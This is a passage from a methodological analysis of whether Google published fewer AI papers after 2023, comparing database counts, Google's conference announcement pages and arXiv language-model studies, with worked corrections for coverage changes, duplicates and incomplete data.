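A single total for several years cannot show a trend, but ETO's company dataset has a table of AI publications by company and year, and marks the years that ETO considers complete. The dataset uses full counting, according to its *Documentation*. ETO last updated the data in October 2025, and its rule of thumb is that the latest two years may be seriously incomplete, so 2023 is probably the last reliable year. ETO archived the dataset in May 2026, so the count for 2024, the first full year under Google's rule, will stay unfinished.

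The dataset also has counts of papers on large language models, which are closer to the subject of the complaints at DeepMind. ETO identifies these papers by having Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash model summarise and classify each abstract. ETO's count of papers at top conferences is less useful here because its list of 13 conferences leaves out ICLR.

An older version of the dataset could help to measure late indexing, the delay between a paper's publication and its appearance in a database. *CSET Private-Sector AI Indicators*, by Melot, Arnold and colleagues, provides the files from June 2024. If Alphabet's count for 2022 is higher in the October 2025 version, some of the difference is probably due to late indexing, though changes in ETO's methods could also have contributed.

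OpenAlex can provide a more recent series. In *Companies Publishing the Most AI Research*, Poleg selects articles whose main topic is AI and groups them by "lineage", which combines a company with its subsidiaries. A paper by Google and DeepMind authors counts once for Alphabet if OpenAlex lists both units under it. Poleg compares 2021–2025 with 2016–2020 and finds Alphabet and Microsoft in the lead. The later period includes nearly two years before ChatGPT, so an analyst would need to count the same articles by year to compare Google's output before and after its release.

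Poleg's filters leave out some relevant work. They may miss a paper that uses AI to predict protein structures because its main topic is biology. Selecting only "articles" also relies on OpenAlex having labelled each document correctly. *Investigating Document Type, Language, Publication Year, and Author Count Discrepancies* (Mongeon, Hare and colleagues, 2025) examines disagreements between OpenAlex and Web of Science on such details. A wrong publication year is particularly harmful in a yearly series because it moves a paper from one year's count to another's.

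### Google's apparent slowdown in 2021

In October 2021 the news site Business Insider reported that reviews by lawyers were slowing Google's AI researchers. *What Can Slow Down the GOOG?* (Arnold, 2021) quotes the site's figures from Google's online records: 925 pieces of AI research in 2019, 962 in 2020, and 618 so far in 2021. Arnold called this "quite a decrease".

Compared directly with 962, 618 is a fall of 36%, but the year still had more than two months to run. If Business Insider counted in mid-October, after nine and a half months, the estimate for the full year is:

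618 ÷ 9.5 × 12 ≈ 780

That is 19% below the 2020 figure. If the count dates from the end of September, the estimate rises to 824, which is 14% below.

Annualising in this way assumes that Google publishes evenly throughout the year, but NeurIPS takes place near the end. If Google's website had listed none of its 177 NeurIPS 2021 papers by October, and its other papers came out evenly, the full-year total would be about 780 + 177 = 957, almost the same as in 2020. The website may have listed some of those papers by then, which would lower the estimate.

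The 2021 estimate may also be too low because Google adds some papers to its website late. By October 2021, Google had had more than nine months to add its last papers from 2020, but only a few weeks to add those from September 2021. If the website still lacked a tenth of the papers published so far in 2021, the true count was 687, and the annual estimate rises to about 867 without adjusting for NeurIPS. A fairer comparison would use the number of 2020 papers that the website listed in October 2020, which an archived copy of the page might show.

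The figures therefore fit anything from no fall to a fall of about a fifth. The lawyers' reviews may still have mattered. The Next Web's *Google channels Big Tobacco with dystopian research censorship* (2021) reports that, according to a researcher who spoke to Business Insider, lawyers crossed out references to "fairness" and "bias". Such edits change what a paper says, and may delay it, without reducing the number of papers. All this happened a year before ChatGPT was released. If Google did slow down in 2021, a comparison that starts that year will understate any later decline.

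### A procedure for counting Google's papers

The analyst should first list every name that counts as Google: Google Research, Google Brain, Google AI, Google Cloud, DeepMind, Google DeepMind, and national offices such as Google UK. Other Alphabet companies, such as the self-driving car firm Waymo, don't belong in the count. The analyst also needs a rule for doubtful cases. A student with a Google fellowship is not a Google researcher, but a paper by an intern who lists both Google and a university as affiliations should count.

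The next step is to search the original affiliation text for these names and add the papers that the database itself links to Google. Both sources are necessary because the text search finds papers that the database failed to link, and the database's links include papers whose affiliation text is blank. Cottier and colleagues inspected three works with blank text, and the database had linked all three correctly.

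The next step is to remove duplicates. Cottier and colleagues removed works with identical titles, ignoring punctuation, and these made up 14% of their initial list. Authors sometimes change a title between the preprint and the conference, so ETO compares titles, abstracts, reference lists and DOIs, the permanent codes that identify publications. It treats two records as the same article if they match on two of these four features, or on one plus the year or the authors' surnames. For a yearly series, the analyst should keep the earliest date, as ETO does. Cottier and colleagues kept whichever copy had more citations, which suited a comparison of companies but could move a paper from December 2022 into 2023. A count of conference papers should use the conference date instead.

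Finally, the analyst should check a random sample by hand for each year and publish the error rates. Precision is the share of papers credited to Google that really have a Google author. To measure it, the analyst opens a sample of the credited papers and reads the affiliations. Recall is the share of Google's real papers that the database credits to Google. Measuring it requires a separate list, such as Google's announcements for NeurIPS and ICML, though the database may handle those papers better than obscure ones. The two rates give a corrected total:

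corrected count = papers credited to Google × precision ÷ recall

Suppose a database credits Google with 1,000 papers in one year and 900 in a later year. Precision is 95% both times, but recall falls from 80% to 70%. The corrected counts are 1,188 and 1,221, so an apparent 10% fall becomes a 3% rise. If each rate comes from a sample of 200 papers, the margin of error on that change is about ±12 percentage points, so the analyst could not tell whether Google's output had risen or fallen. Samples four times as large would halve the margin.

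## Count papers at NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR

For each major AI conference, Google posts a web page that gives the number of Google papers accepted and lists their titles and authors. These pages are the quickest way to see how much the company publishes, and using them requires no database. But between 2022 and 2025 Google changed which parts of the company the pages cover, so the numbers can rise or fall even when researchers publish the same number of papers.

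### What Google announced

Cat Armato (2022), a Google programme manager, reported nearly 100 publications in *Google at ICLR 2022* and, three months later, over 100 in *Google at ICML 2022*. Neither page mentions DeepMind, which was still separate and made its own announcements. The ICLR 2023 page, from Google Research (2023), doesn't mention DeepMind either, although the conference opened eleven days after Google announced the merger.

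Google Research (2023) reported a total of over 120 papers at ICML 2023 and referred readers to Google DeepMind's blog for that laboratory's part in the conference. Google Research did the same for NeurIPS 2023, as did Google Research (2024) for ICLR 2024. For NeurIPS 2024, Google Research (2024) used narrower wording, crediting over 120 papers to "Google Research" where the previous year's page had said "Google".

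The coverage widened in 2025. Google Research (2025) attributed the ICLR papers to researchers "from across Google". For ICML, Google Research (2025) named Google Research, Google DeepMind "and more", and it used almost the same words for NeurIPS (Google Research, 2025).

The table compares the stated totals with a hand count of the papers on each page, leaving out repeats.

| Conference | Stated number | Papers listed | Part of the company |
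|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR 2022 | Nearly 100 | 91 | Google, no mention of DeepMind |
| ICLR 2023 | Over 100 | 104 | Google, no mention of DeepMind |
| ICLR 2024 | Over 85 | 86 | Google, with DeepMind on its own blog |
| ICLR 2025 | Over 125 | 164 | "Across Google" |
| ICML 2022 | Over 100 | 96 | Google, no mention of DeepMind |
| ICML 2023 | Over 120 | 123 | Google, with DeepMind on its own blog |
| ICML 2025 | Over 140 | 143 | Google Research, Google DeepMind and others |
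| NeurIPS 2023 | Over 170 | 175 | Google, with DeepMind on its own blog |
| NeurIPS 2024 | Over 120 | 124 | Google Research |
| NeurIPS 2025 | Over 175 | 178 | Google Research, Google DeepMind and others |

Google's stated paper count at NeurIPS fell by 29% in 2024 and then rose by 46%. Its ICLR count had a similar dip in 2024. A reader who took these numbers at face value, and knew only that Google had tightened its rules in 2023, might conclude that the rules worked for a year and then lapsed.

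### Mistakes in the stated numbers and the lists

Google rounds its stated numbers, usually down to a multiple of five or ten. They are normally only a few papers below the number listed, but at ICLR 2025 the gap is 39. Google stated "over 125" papers, while its page lists 164, made up of 131 in the main list and another 14 talks and 19 posters shown separately with their session times. Google may have counted only the main list. The stated numbers show Google's ICLR papers rising by about 25% between 2023 and 2025, while the lists show a rise of 58%. The stated number can also be too high. Google claimed over 100 publications at ICML 2022, but its page lists 96.

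The lists also need duplicates removed, because papers chosen for talks or prizes often appear twice. *DreamFusion*, a method for making 3D objects from text, is listed twice on the ICLR 2023 page. Removing identical titles catches most duplicates, but it would miss a paper on the NeurIPS 2024 page that appears with the same authors once as *Fine-Grained Analysis of In-Context Linear Estimation* and once with the subtitle "Data, Architecture, and Beyond".

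One paper on recurrent neural networks is on both the ICLR 2023 and ICLR 2024 pages, so anyone adding up the two years would count it twice. The ICLR 2024 page also includes the paper on Parti, an image generator that Google unveiled in June 2022, before ChatGPT came out. It is probably there because ICLR lets some authors present work that a journal has already published. Anyone using the lists to date a change in policy should remove such papers.

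Some entries have the wrong authors. The NeurIPS 2025 page credits *HouseLayout3D*, a benchmark for working out building layouts, to the same long list of people as a paper about making AI models forget data. The ICLR 2024 page gives *Context-Aware Meta-Learning* the same authors as a privacy paper from the year before. In both cases an analyst would have to open the paper to find out whether anyone from Google worked on it.

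The 178 entries on the NeurIPS 2025 list also include five from the conference's Creative AI programme. Without them the total is 173. About two dozen of the 178 have at least one author whom Google marks as having done the work "while at Google", typically an intern or someone who has since left. A database that relies on printed affiliations may miss some of these papers if the author listed only a new employer.

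Most of these mistakes change a total by no more than a few per cent. The change in coverage could have a much larger effect, because it adds or removes a whole laboratory.

### Whether the dip in 2024 was real

One way to check whether the 2024 dip is real is to track the same researchers from page to page. If Google's researchers did publish less that year, the lists should have fewer papers from every part of the company, but if the pages just stopped covering one part, only that part's researchers should disappear.

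For each of three groups, the next table shows how many papers have at least one of six senior researchers from that group as an author.

- **Google Research:** Vincent Cohen-Addad, Badih Ghazi, Yishay Mansour, Vahab Mirrokni, Mehryar Mohri and Shay Moran, who work mostly on theory and algorithms.
- **Brain:** David Fleet, Quoc Le, Kevin Murphy, Tim Salimans, Dale Schuurmans and Charles Sutton, who became part of Google DeepMind in the merger.
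- **DeepMind:** André Barreto, Will Dabney, Razvan Pascanu, Doina Precup, Tom Schaul and Satinder Singh, who were at DeepMind before the merger.

| Conference | Papers listed | Google Research six | Brain six | DeepMind six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR 2022 | 91 | 0 | 7 | 1 |
| ICLR 2023 | 104 | 2 | 11 | 0 |
| ICLR 2024 | 86 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| ICLR 2025 | 164 | 4 | 7 | 4 |
| ICML 2022 | 96 | 9 | 5 | 1 |
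| ICML 2023 | 123 | 16 | 6 | 1 |
| ICML 2025 | 143 | 19 | 6 | 6 |
| NeurIPS 2023 | 175 | 19 | 6 | 0 |
| NeurIPS 2024 | 124 | 18 | 3 | 0 |
| NeurIPS 2025 | 178 | 19 | 3 | 9 |

The six DeepMind researchers wrote only 4 of the 799 papers on the 2022–2024 pages, but 19 of the 485 on the 2025 pages. All of them had been publishing steadily for years, so the earlier pages must have left out most of DeepMind's own work. The few exceptions were probably joint papers with someone at Google. For instance, the ICML 2022 page lists *Unified Scaling Laws for Routed Language Models*, which was almost entirely the work of DeepMind researchers.

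A change in coverage seems to explain the dip at ICLR. The six Brain researchers had 11 papers on the 2023 page, none on the 2024 page and 7 on the 2025 page. The whole list shrank by 18 papers in 2024, so these six account for more than half of the net fall. Google Research probably left their papers for Google DeepMind to list on its blog in 2024 and resumed listing them in 2025, since it is very unlikely that all six stopped submitting to ICLR for a year and then started again.

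The cause of the dip at NeurIPS is less clear. The Google Research group had 19 papers in 2023, 18 in 2024 and 19 in 2025, while the whole list fell by 51 papers and then recovered, so most of the missing papers probably came from elsewhere in the company. The Brain group dropped from 6 papers to 3, which fits a change in coverage, but it stayed at 3 in 2025, when the page covered its laboratory again. DeepMind's original researchers account for at least part of the recovery. Coverage is still the most likely explanation for most of the dip, but some former Brain researchers may also have published less at NeurIPS.

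Eighteen people are a small sample, and one prolific author can dominate a group. Schuurmans was an author of 9 of the Brain group's 11 papers at ICLR 2023. A stronger test would take everyone who had a paper at these conferences in 2021, sort them by unit, and follow all of them. The people should be chosen from a year before the comparison starts. Authors picked because they had several papers in 2023 will tend to have fewer in 2024 even if nothing has changed, since some of them were having a good year.

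The Google Research group's steady output is also weak evidence about secrecy. Its members write about subjects such as clustering, auctions and privacy, and a rival could not use most of that work to build a better chatbot.

### Adding DeepMind to the earlier years

Since the 2025 pages cover DeepMind and the pages for 2022 and 2023 mostly don't, comparing them directly exaggerates Google's growth. The right correction is to add the DeepMind papers that Google's earlier pages left out. Without a count of those papers, an analyst can still work out how many it would take to cancel the apparent rise:

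DeepMind papers needed = papers listed in 2025 − papers listed in the earlier year

| Earlier conference | Listed then | Listed in 2025 | DeepMind papers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR 2022 | 91 | 164 | 73 |
| ICLR 2023 | 104 | 164 | 60 |
| ICML 2022 | 96 | 143 | 47 |
| ICML 2023 | 123 | 143 | 20 |

DeepMind had 47 papers at NeurIPS 2022, a larger conference than ICLR, so it is unlikely to have had 73 papers at ICLR 2022 that weren't on Google's page. Google's output at ICLR therefore probably did rise. Whether it rose at ICML depends on the starting year. Twenty missing DeepMind papers would cancel the rise since 2023, and DeepMind may well have had more than that.

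The 2023 ICLR and ICML conferences make the better baseline here, because both had deadlines before Google's February 2023 rule. Suppose Google's pages left out 40 DeepMind papers at each 2023 conference. Google's total at ICLR would have risen 14%, from 144 in 2023 to 164 in 2025, and its total at ICML would have fallen 12%, from 163 to 143. The combined total would have been 307 in both years.

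The result depends on how many papers are assumed to be missing. With 20 missing at each conference, the combined total rises by 15%, and with 60 it falls by 12%. Nothing in that range looks like a collapse in publishing, or like the growth of more than a third in the uncorrected lists.

The people-based test helps narrow the range for NeurIPS 2023, which was 180 to about 347 distinct papers. The low end assumed that Google DeepMind's list contained nearly everything on Google's. That now looks implausible. If it were true, there would be only about five papers by DeepMind's original researchers that Google hadn't already listed, yet none of the six DeepMind researchers in the table appears on Google's page.

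A better estimate starts with Google's 175 papers and adds DeepMind's probable output. If DeepMind's original staff had kept the share of the conference they had in 2022, they would have had about 58 papers in 2023. With their higher share from 2021, they would have had about 121. The total for all of Google would then be:

175 + 58 = 233, or 175 + 121 = 296

Google's 2025 page covers the whole company and lists 178 papers, 24% below the lower estimate for 2023 and 40% below the higher one. Joint papers by Google and DeepMind would reduce those estimates, because Google's 2023 page already included some of them. Papers by former Brain staff that appeared only on Google DeepMind's list would raise the estimates.

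Luck in peer review would not normally produce a fall this large. If about a quarter of submissions are accepted, the total for a company with 200 accepted papers would vary by about 12 from chance alone, and the difference between two such years by about 17. The estimated fall is at least 55. If the 2025 page is complete, that would be fair evidence that Google published fewer NeurIPS papers after 2023.

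### Google's share, and a ranking that disagrees

There is some reason to doubt that the 2025 page is complete. AI World, which ranks institutions by their conference papers, reportedly put Google first at NeurIPS 2025 with 4.84% of papers. Google's own list gives a much lower share. If the conference accepted 5,526 papers, another reported figure, then:

178 ÷ 5,526 = 3.2%

If both percentages describe the same conference, AI World must have credited Google with more papers or divided by a smaller total. A 4.84% share of the same 5,526 papers would be about 267, or 89 more than Google listed. Google's 178 papers would be 4.84% of about 3,680, a total AI World might have reached by leaving out papers whose affiliations it didn't have.

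Fractional counting alone would not explain the gap, because applying it to Google's list would bring the share below 3.2%. Dividing by the number of institutional credits instead of papers would also lower it, because most papers have authors from several institutions.

To find out which explanation is right, an analyst could take 50 of the papers that AI World credits to Google, look for them on Google's page, and read the affiliations on any that are missing. If Google's page is complete, nearly all 50 should be there. If it lacks 89 papers, only about 33 should be there, and the other 17 should each have an author affiliated with Google.

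The outcome affects the trend as well as the ranking. If Google had 267 NeurIPS papers in 2025, its output would be 15% above the lower estimate for 2023 and 10% below the higher one, rather than 24% to 40% below them. Even after all the corrections, Google's conference pages alone therefore cannot show that it published less at NeurIPS in 2025 than in 2023.

Google's share of the conference has probably fallen in either case. NeurIPS accepted about 3,500 papers in 2023, so the estimates of 233 and 296 papers amount to 6.7% and 8.5%, both well above 4.84%. But if the reported total for 2025 is right, the conference grew by 58% in two years, which could account for much of the decline without any change at Google.

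Google's share was somewhat higher at ICML 2025, where its 143 papers were 4.4% of a reported 3,260, or 4.3% using the stated minimum of 140. The lower share at NeurIPS, 3.2%, is another hint that the NeurIPS list may be incomplete, though Google's researchers may simply have sent more of their work to ICML.

First place in a ranking is weak evidence about openness. A company can stay first while its output falls. Listing Google Research and Google DeepMind separately could also push both below a large university.

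### The missing conferences and 2026

The most useful addition to the series would be Google's own total for NeurIPS 2022. Google Research's *2022 blog posts* (2022) lists a post called "Google at NeurIPS 2022", dated 28 November, two days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Combining Google's list with DeepMind's 47 papers and removing the overlap would give a company-wide count from before both ChatGPT and the new rule, without having to estimate DeepMind's output.

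For 2023 and 2024, the analyst should combine each of Google's lists with Google DeepMind's list for the same conference, comparing both titles and authors to find papers that appear on both. The analyst should also count papers at ICML 2024, since it was the first ICML with a deadline after the rule.

An analyst can also use Google's pages to make a fractional count, because they print Google researchers' names in bold. The pages are less useful for separating Google Research from Google DeepMind. On the NeurIPS 2025 page, only one author has "GDM", for Google DeepMind, after his name. To build a separate series for DeepMind, an analyst would have to take the affiliations from the papers.

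In principle, 2026 should be easier to compare with 2025, because Google had by then begun to cover the whole company on one page. It reportedly announced over 95 papers at ICLR 2026 and over 130 at ICML 2026. The ICML figure is about 10 below the previous year's, well within what chance could produce. The ICLR figure is 24% below the stated number for 2025, and 42% below the 164 papers that Google actually listed that year. This could be the clearest fall in the series, or Google may again have left some talks and posters out of the stated total. Counting the entries on the 2026 page, and checking that it still covers Google DeepMind, would show which.

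## Count preprints on arXiv

Google decides which papers go on its conference pages, and it has changed what those pages cover. arXiv is a record that Google doesn't compile, and it gives an exact date for every paper. The best-known evidence that Google's publishing changed in 2023, a fall in its share of papers on language models, also comes from arXiv.

### What arXiv adds and what it lacks

The main advantage is speed. According to Shape of Code (2026), a blog about software research, peer-reviewed publication usually comes a year or two after the research is done, while a preprint appears the day after its author uploads it. For example, Movva, Balachandar and colleagues (2023) posted *Large language models shape and are shaped by society* on arXiv in July 2023, and a conference published the revised study, *Topics, Authors, and Institutions in Large Language Model Research* (2024),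 eleven months later.

The short delay before papers appear on arXiv makes it easier to date a change in policy. Suppose Google had held back every paper for six months from February 2023, when Jeff Dean announced the new rule. Its arXiv count would have dropped to almost nothing within days and recovered in August. The first sign at the main conferences would have come that December, at NeurIPS.

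arXiv also includes work that companies never submit for review. Developers often describe a new model in a technical report, as Google did with Gemini, and post it without sending it to a conference. Papers that reviewers rejected are there too, so a preprint count depends much less on luck in peer review. It still isn't a full record of what Google releases, because nobody has to post on arXiv.

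The main weakness of counting preprints on arXiv is that few records include affiliations, so an analyst has to get them from another database or from the papers themselves. Maganur and Kejriwal (2026) tried both for 127,065 preprints in cs.AI, arXiv's artificial intelligence category. They looked up each paper in OpenAlex and, if it was missing, read the web version on arXiv. An OpenAI language model, GPT-4o-mini, then labelled the paper as academic, industry, mixed or unknown. For papers with no recognisable institution, a second pass used the authors' email addresses, which raised accuracy on a test set of 100 papers from 87% to 93%. About a third of the preprints still remained unknown.

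| Year | cs.AI preprints | Unknown affiliation | Unknown as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 12,520 | 4,021 | 32% |
| 2022 | 14,805 | 4,438 | 30% |
| 2023 | 21,847 | 6,221 | 28% |
| 2024 | 33,061 | 9,720 | 29% |
| 2025 | 44,832 | 16,462 | 37% |

The jump in 2025 is large enough to create a false trend. If Google had 200 of these papers in both 2024 and 2025, and its papers ended up unknown as often as everyone else's, an analyst would find 141 in the first year and 127 in the second, an apparent fall of 10%. Maganur and Kejriwal checked 50 of the unknown papers from 2025 by hand and found that 38% had at least one company author. At that rate, they missed about 6,300 papers with company authors that year, compared with the roughly 10,000 they identified.

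Counts for the newest months are the least reliable. In December 2025 they found only 12 papers written jointly by companies and universities, out of more than 3,000, when such papers usually make up 15% to 25% of the total. They attributed the drop to incomplete data and left the month out of their conclusions. Someone looking for signs of secrecy could easily have mistaken it for a sudden end to collaboration.

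### Google's share of language-model papers

Movva and colleagues analysed 16,979 papers on language models posted on arXiv between January 2018 and 7 September 2023. They started with about 418,000 papers in computer science and statistics and kept those with at least one of twelve keywords in the title or abstract. To find the authors' employers, they searched the first 100 lines of each paper for email addresses. They found at least one address in 86% of the papers, or 83% after excluding general services such as Gmail.

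Google's share of the papers fell from 6.7% before 2023 to 3.8% in 2023, the largest drop among 321 institutions. Microsoft, Amazon and Meta also lost share. Movva and colleagues write in their abstract that industry's overall share fell in 2023, largely because of "reduced output from Google and other Big Tech companies". They add that universities in Asia were publishing more.

They tested the changes with a chi-square test, which compares the number of papers in each period with the number expected if the institution's share had stayed the same. They also corrected for the number of institutions, because testing 321 of them at the usual 5% level would otherwise produce about 16 false alarms.

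A rough version of the test compares Google's 2023 paper count with the count expected if its share had stayed constant. Its share over the whole period was about 5.6%, which would have meant about 360 papers in 2023, but the reported 3.8% implies only 244. The chi-square statistic for this gap is about 64, and anything above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level for a single comparison. Even after multiplying by 321, the probability of such a gap arising by chance is less than one in a billion.

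The fall in share is therefore not due to chance, but the test cannot show why it happened or whether Google posted fewer papers. Movva and colleagues also warn that nine months is a short period, that conference timing affects which papers it includes, and that their topic and affiliation labels contain errors.

### Whether Google posted fewer papers

"Reduced output" suggests a smaller number of papers, but a share can fall while the number rises. The two are related as follows:

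change in Google's papers = (later share ÷ earlier share) × growth in all papers

Google's share fell to 0.57 of its earlier level (3.8 ÷ 6.7), so its number of papers fell only if the field grew less than 1.76-fold (6.7 ÷ 3.8).

The field grew much more than that. Movva and colleagues report 6,427 papers for 250 days (8.2 months) of 2023, which leaves 10,552 for the previous five years.

| | 2018–2022 | 1 January–7 September 2023 | Later ÷ earlier |
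|---|---|---|---|
| Language-model papers | 10,552 | 6,427 | |
| Papers per month | 176 | 782 | 4.4 |
| Google's share | 6.7% | 3.8% | 0.57 |
| Google's papers (estimate) | 707 | 244 | |
| Google's papers per month (estimate) | 11.8 | 29.7 | 2.5 |

Google's monthly output was about two and a half times its average for 2018 to 2022. If the reported shares are percentages of only the papers with a usable email address, Google's totals would be closer to 587 and 203, but the ratio between the monthly figures would be the same.

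The estimate also makes a general embargo very unlikely. If Google had held back all its language-model papers for six months from February, nearly all of the 244 papers would have had to appear in January or in the last few weeks of the data.

A five-year average is easy to exceed, however, because hardly anyone was writing about these models in 2018. A comparison with 2022 would be more useful, but the published totals are not enough to make one. At its 2023 pace, Google would have posted about 357 papers in a full year. That would be a fall only if Google had posted more than 357 in 2022, over half of its 707 for all five years.

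Whether this is plausible depends on how quickly Google's output had been growing. If it grew by 50% a year from 2018, Google posted about 271 papers in 2022, and the 2023 pace was 31% higher. If it doubled every year, Google posted about 365 in 2022, and the 2023 pace was 2% lower. Google and others were already writing a lot about language models in 2019 and 2020, so steady doubling up to 2022 seems unlikely. Google's count probably rose from 2022 to 2023, although a small fall is possible.

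Movva and colleagues released their annotated dataset and code, so an analyst could settle this without collecting new data by counting Google's papers from 1 January to 7 September in both 2022 and 2023. Comparing the same months would also remove seasonal effects.

### Whether the fall in share comes from the method

Even if Google posted more papers, its output grew much more slowly than the field's. The thousands of newcomers ChatGPT brought in may explain part of the gap, but Google also lost ground to experienced researchers. Of the 6,427 papers in 2023, 61% had a first author who had not written about language models in the previous five years, and 1,490 came from teams made up entirely of such people. Removing all 1,490, and assuming that Google wrote none of them, raises its share only to 4.9% (244 ÷ 4,937), still well below the earlier 6.7%.

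The choice of keywords could also have affected the result. Two of the twelve are general phrases, "language model" and "foundation model" (a large model that people can adapt to many tasks). The other ten are model names: ChatGPT, LLaMA, GPT-J, GPT-Neo, GPT-2, GPT-3, GPT-4, XLNet, PaLM and BERT. BERT and PaLM are Google models, and Google researchers helped create XLNet. BERT came out in 2018 and was a standard tool in language research for several years, so the search may have found an unusually large share of Google's earlier work.

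But the keyword "BERT" also found papers by everyone else, so it raises Google's early share only if Google wrote a larger share of the BERT papers than of other language-model papers. An analyst can check this by recounting with only the phrase "language model". If Google's early share stays near 6.7%, including model names in the search made little difference.

Some of Google's other models, such as the conversational model LaMDA, are not on the list. Movva and colleagues left out models with fewer than ten matches, as well as names with many false matches, such as Claude. They then read 50 abstracts that mentioned one of the omitted models and found another keyword in every one, so the omissions probably excluded very few Google papers. They also checked 169 of the selected papers and judged 153 definitely relevant, 15 somewhat relevant and one irrelevant.

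The word "ChatGPT" is more of a concern, because it brings in papers on subjects that Google had little reason to study, such as how a competitor's product performs in the classroom. Papers on applications of ChatGPT and similar models rose from 0.9% of the total to 7.2%, and papers on their effects on society rose from 0.9% to 3.2%. If Google wrote none of these papers, its share of the remaining papers fell from 6.8% to 4.2%, a drop of 38%, compared with 43% when they are included. The growth in ChatGPT papers therefore explains only a small part of the fall in Google's share.

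The search for email addresses could have caused a larger error. A report with hundreds of authors may have no addresses in its first 100 lines, or none at all. If this became more common at Google, the company would have seemed to publish less. But to explain the whole fall, the proportion of Google papers with a usable address would have had to drop from 83% to about 47%. Movva and colleagues checked 50 papers without addresses and saw no type of institution overrepresented among them. That is reassuring about universities and companies in general, but 50 papers would typically include only two or three from Google.

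They also counted DeepMind separately from Google, presumably because its researchers used a different email domain. After Google Brain and DeepMind merged in April 2023, Google's share would have risen if DeepMind staff switched to Google addresses and fallen if Brain staff switched to DeepMind ones. To keep its 6.7% share, Google would have needed about 431 papers in 2023, or 187 more than it had. DeepMind probably didn't have 187 papers in nine months, since it ranked outside the top 50 institutions for the whole period. But the 3.8% still leaves out papers counted under DeepMind, so an analyst should recount with both domains combined.

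The end date is harder to correct for. The data stop about seven months after Dean's announcement, which is too soon to show much effect from moving researchers to product work, and the earliest 2023 papers came out before the announcement. The data also stop just before late September, when NeurIPS announced its decisions and ICLR took submissions. Many authors post their work at that time, and the 2018–2022 figures include five full autumns. If Google posts an unusually large share of its papers in autumn, the 2023 figure is too low.

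### Later studies of language-model papers

No published study appears to have tracked Google's yearly or monthly share past September 2023. Several later studies include Google, but they combine the years or don't name companies.

*The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (2025) counts papers on foundation models from 2022 to 2024. Google and Microsoft have the most papers, followed by Tsinghua University, Meta and Stanford University. The 163 companies in the count have 1,425 papers, an average of about 9 each, but the standard deviation is 29, so a few companies must account for a large part of the total.

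Google is at the top of the ranking, so it is very unlikely to have stopped publishing in this field. But the ranking combines papers from 2022 to 2024, so it can't be used to tell whether Google's output rose or fell during that time. A company with 150 papers in 2022, 100 in 2023 and 50 in 2024 would rank the same as one with 50, 100 and 150.

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) uses a better definition of Google, which includes DeepMind. It counts 969 Google papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, after adjusting for authorship, compared with 64 for OpenAI and 62 for Anthropic. Google's average of about 15 a month can't be compared directly with the earlier estimate of 30 a month in 2023, because the adjusted count gives Google only part of the credit for joint papers and the two studies chose papers differently. A yearly breakdown of the 969 would be valuable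 because the period includes nearly two years after the merger.

Maganur and Kejriwal cover the right years, 2021 to 2025, but report results only for academic, industry and mixed papers. Their language model also listed the institutions it found on each paper, so their files may already contain the data for a Google series, although it would have the gaps described above.

*Where is the acceleration of science?* (Brand, 2026) found that yearly output in cs.AI had more than quadrupled in recent years. In the table above, it grew 3.6-fold between 2021 and 2025. A company that posted the same number of cs.AI papers in both years would have lost 72% of its share, a far larger fall than Google's in 2023.

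The meaning of "language-model paper" has changed too. *LLLMs* (2025), a survey of research on the limitations of language models, found that by late 2024 papers about these models made up just over 30% of the arXiv papers it examined and more than 75% of the papers at ACL, the language-processing conference. Brand found that over 40% of his sample of computer-science papers mention them, and Shape of Code puts the figure at 70% for new preprints on software engineering. In 2019 a paper that mentioned a language model was usually about language processing, but by 2026 it might be about testing software, so Google's share of such papers is a weaker indication of how open it is with the research behind its own models.

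Larger teams can also inflate paper counts. The average number of authors on a cs.AI paper rose from 4.4 in 2021 to 5.5 in 2025. Brand found that researchers who had posted on arXiv before 2020 were appearing on many more papers each year, but their output was roughly flat when he divided the credit for each paper among its authors. Google's full count could likewise rise just because its researchers were joining more projects run by other people.

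### How to extend the Google series

The first step is to reproduce the 6.7% and 3.8% from the released dataset, then group the papers by month. The monthly counts give a proper figure for 2022 and show whether Google's count changed after February 2023. Reproducing the percentages also tests the analyst's method, which should match them on the same papers before anyone applies it to later ones.

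For papers after September 2023, the analyst can download arXiv's records from Kaggle, a site for sharing datasets. According to *Human-LLM Coevolution* (2025), Kaggle updates them weekly. The records include titles, abstracts and dates, and the analyst should use the date of first submission. Removing papers that their authors have withdrawn is also worthwhile, and a separate dataset lists more than 14,000 of these up to September 2024.

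The analyst should then select papers using two keyword lists. The original twelve keywords keep the series consistent with the published result, but they are going out of date. They don't include "Gemini" or "LLM", the usual abbreviation for "large language model". They are also case-sensitive for model names, so they find "LLaMA" but not "Llama", the spelling Meta adopted in July 2023. A second, longer list should include these terms, and the analyst should apply it to every year from 2018. If the two lists show different trends for Google, the choice of keywords is affecting the result.

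The count would be more relevant to the dispute if it included only papers about building or training large models, not those that merely use one. A language model can sort the abstracts cheaply. Maganur and Kejriwal paid less than $20 to label the affiliations of all the papers in their study. Someone still needs to check a sample from each year by hand, without seeing which company wrote each paper.

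To find Google's authors, the analyst should combine email addresses with the affiliations printed on the papers, and accept both Google and DeepMind addresses. COMET's dataset already has this text for most arXiv papers up to December 2025. This method will find some Google papers that a search for addresses alone would miss, so the analyst has to use it for the earlier years as well.

The results should show Google's papers per month, with its share as a second line, and compare each month with the same month in other years, because the number of papers posted to arXiv varies a lot with the time of year. Between 2018 and 2024, authors posted the fewest papers in a February and the most in an October. A fractional count would show whether any growth comes only from larger teams. The latest few months are best left out until their affiliation data is more complete.

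Even careful counting will not detect small changes. If Google posts about 360 language-model papers a year, chance alone would typically move that number by about 19, and the difference between two years by about 27, so a rise or fall of less than about 15% could be luck. With about 30 papers a month, the count would have to change by roughly half from one month to the next before chance became an unlikely explanation.

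## Rank highly cited papers

Counts of conference papers and preprints give a minor result the same weight as a breakthrough, so a company's total would barely change if it withheld its best papers but went on publishing hundreds of others. Suppose a company normally publishes 500 papers a year, 20 of which end up among the year's 100 most cited in AI. If it began to withhold ten of those 20, its total would fall by only 2%, but its count in the top 100 would fall by half.

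Two published rankings cover years before and after Google tightened its publication rules in February 2023. In both, Google lost more than half of its places in the top 100 between 2022 and 2023, a steeper fall than any in the conference or preprint data. The fall has several possible causes, including Google withholding research.

### How to build a ranking

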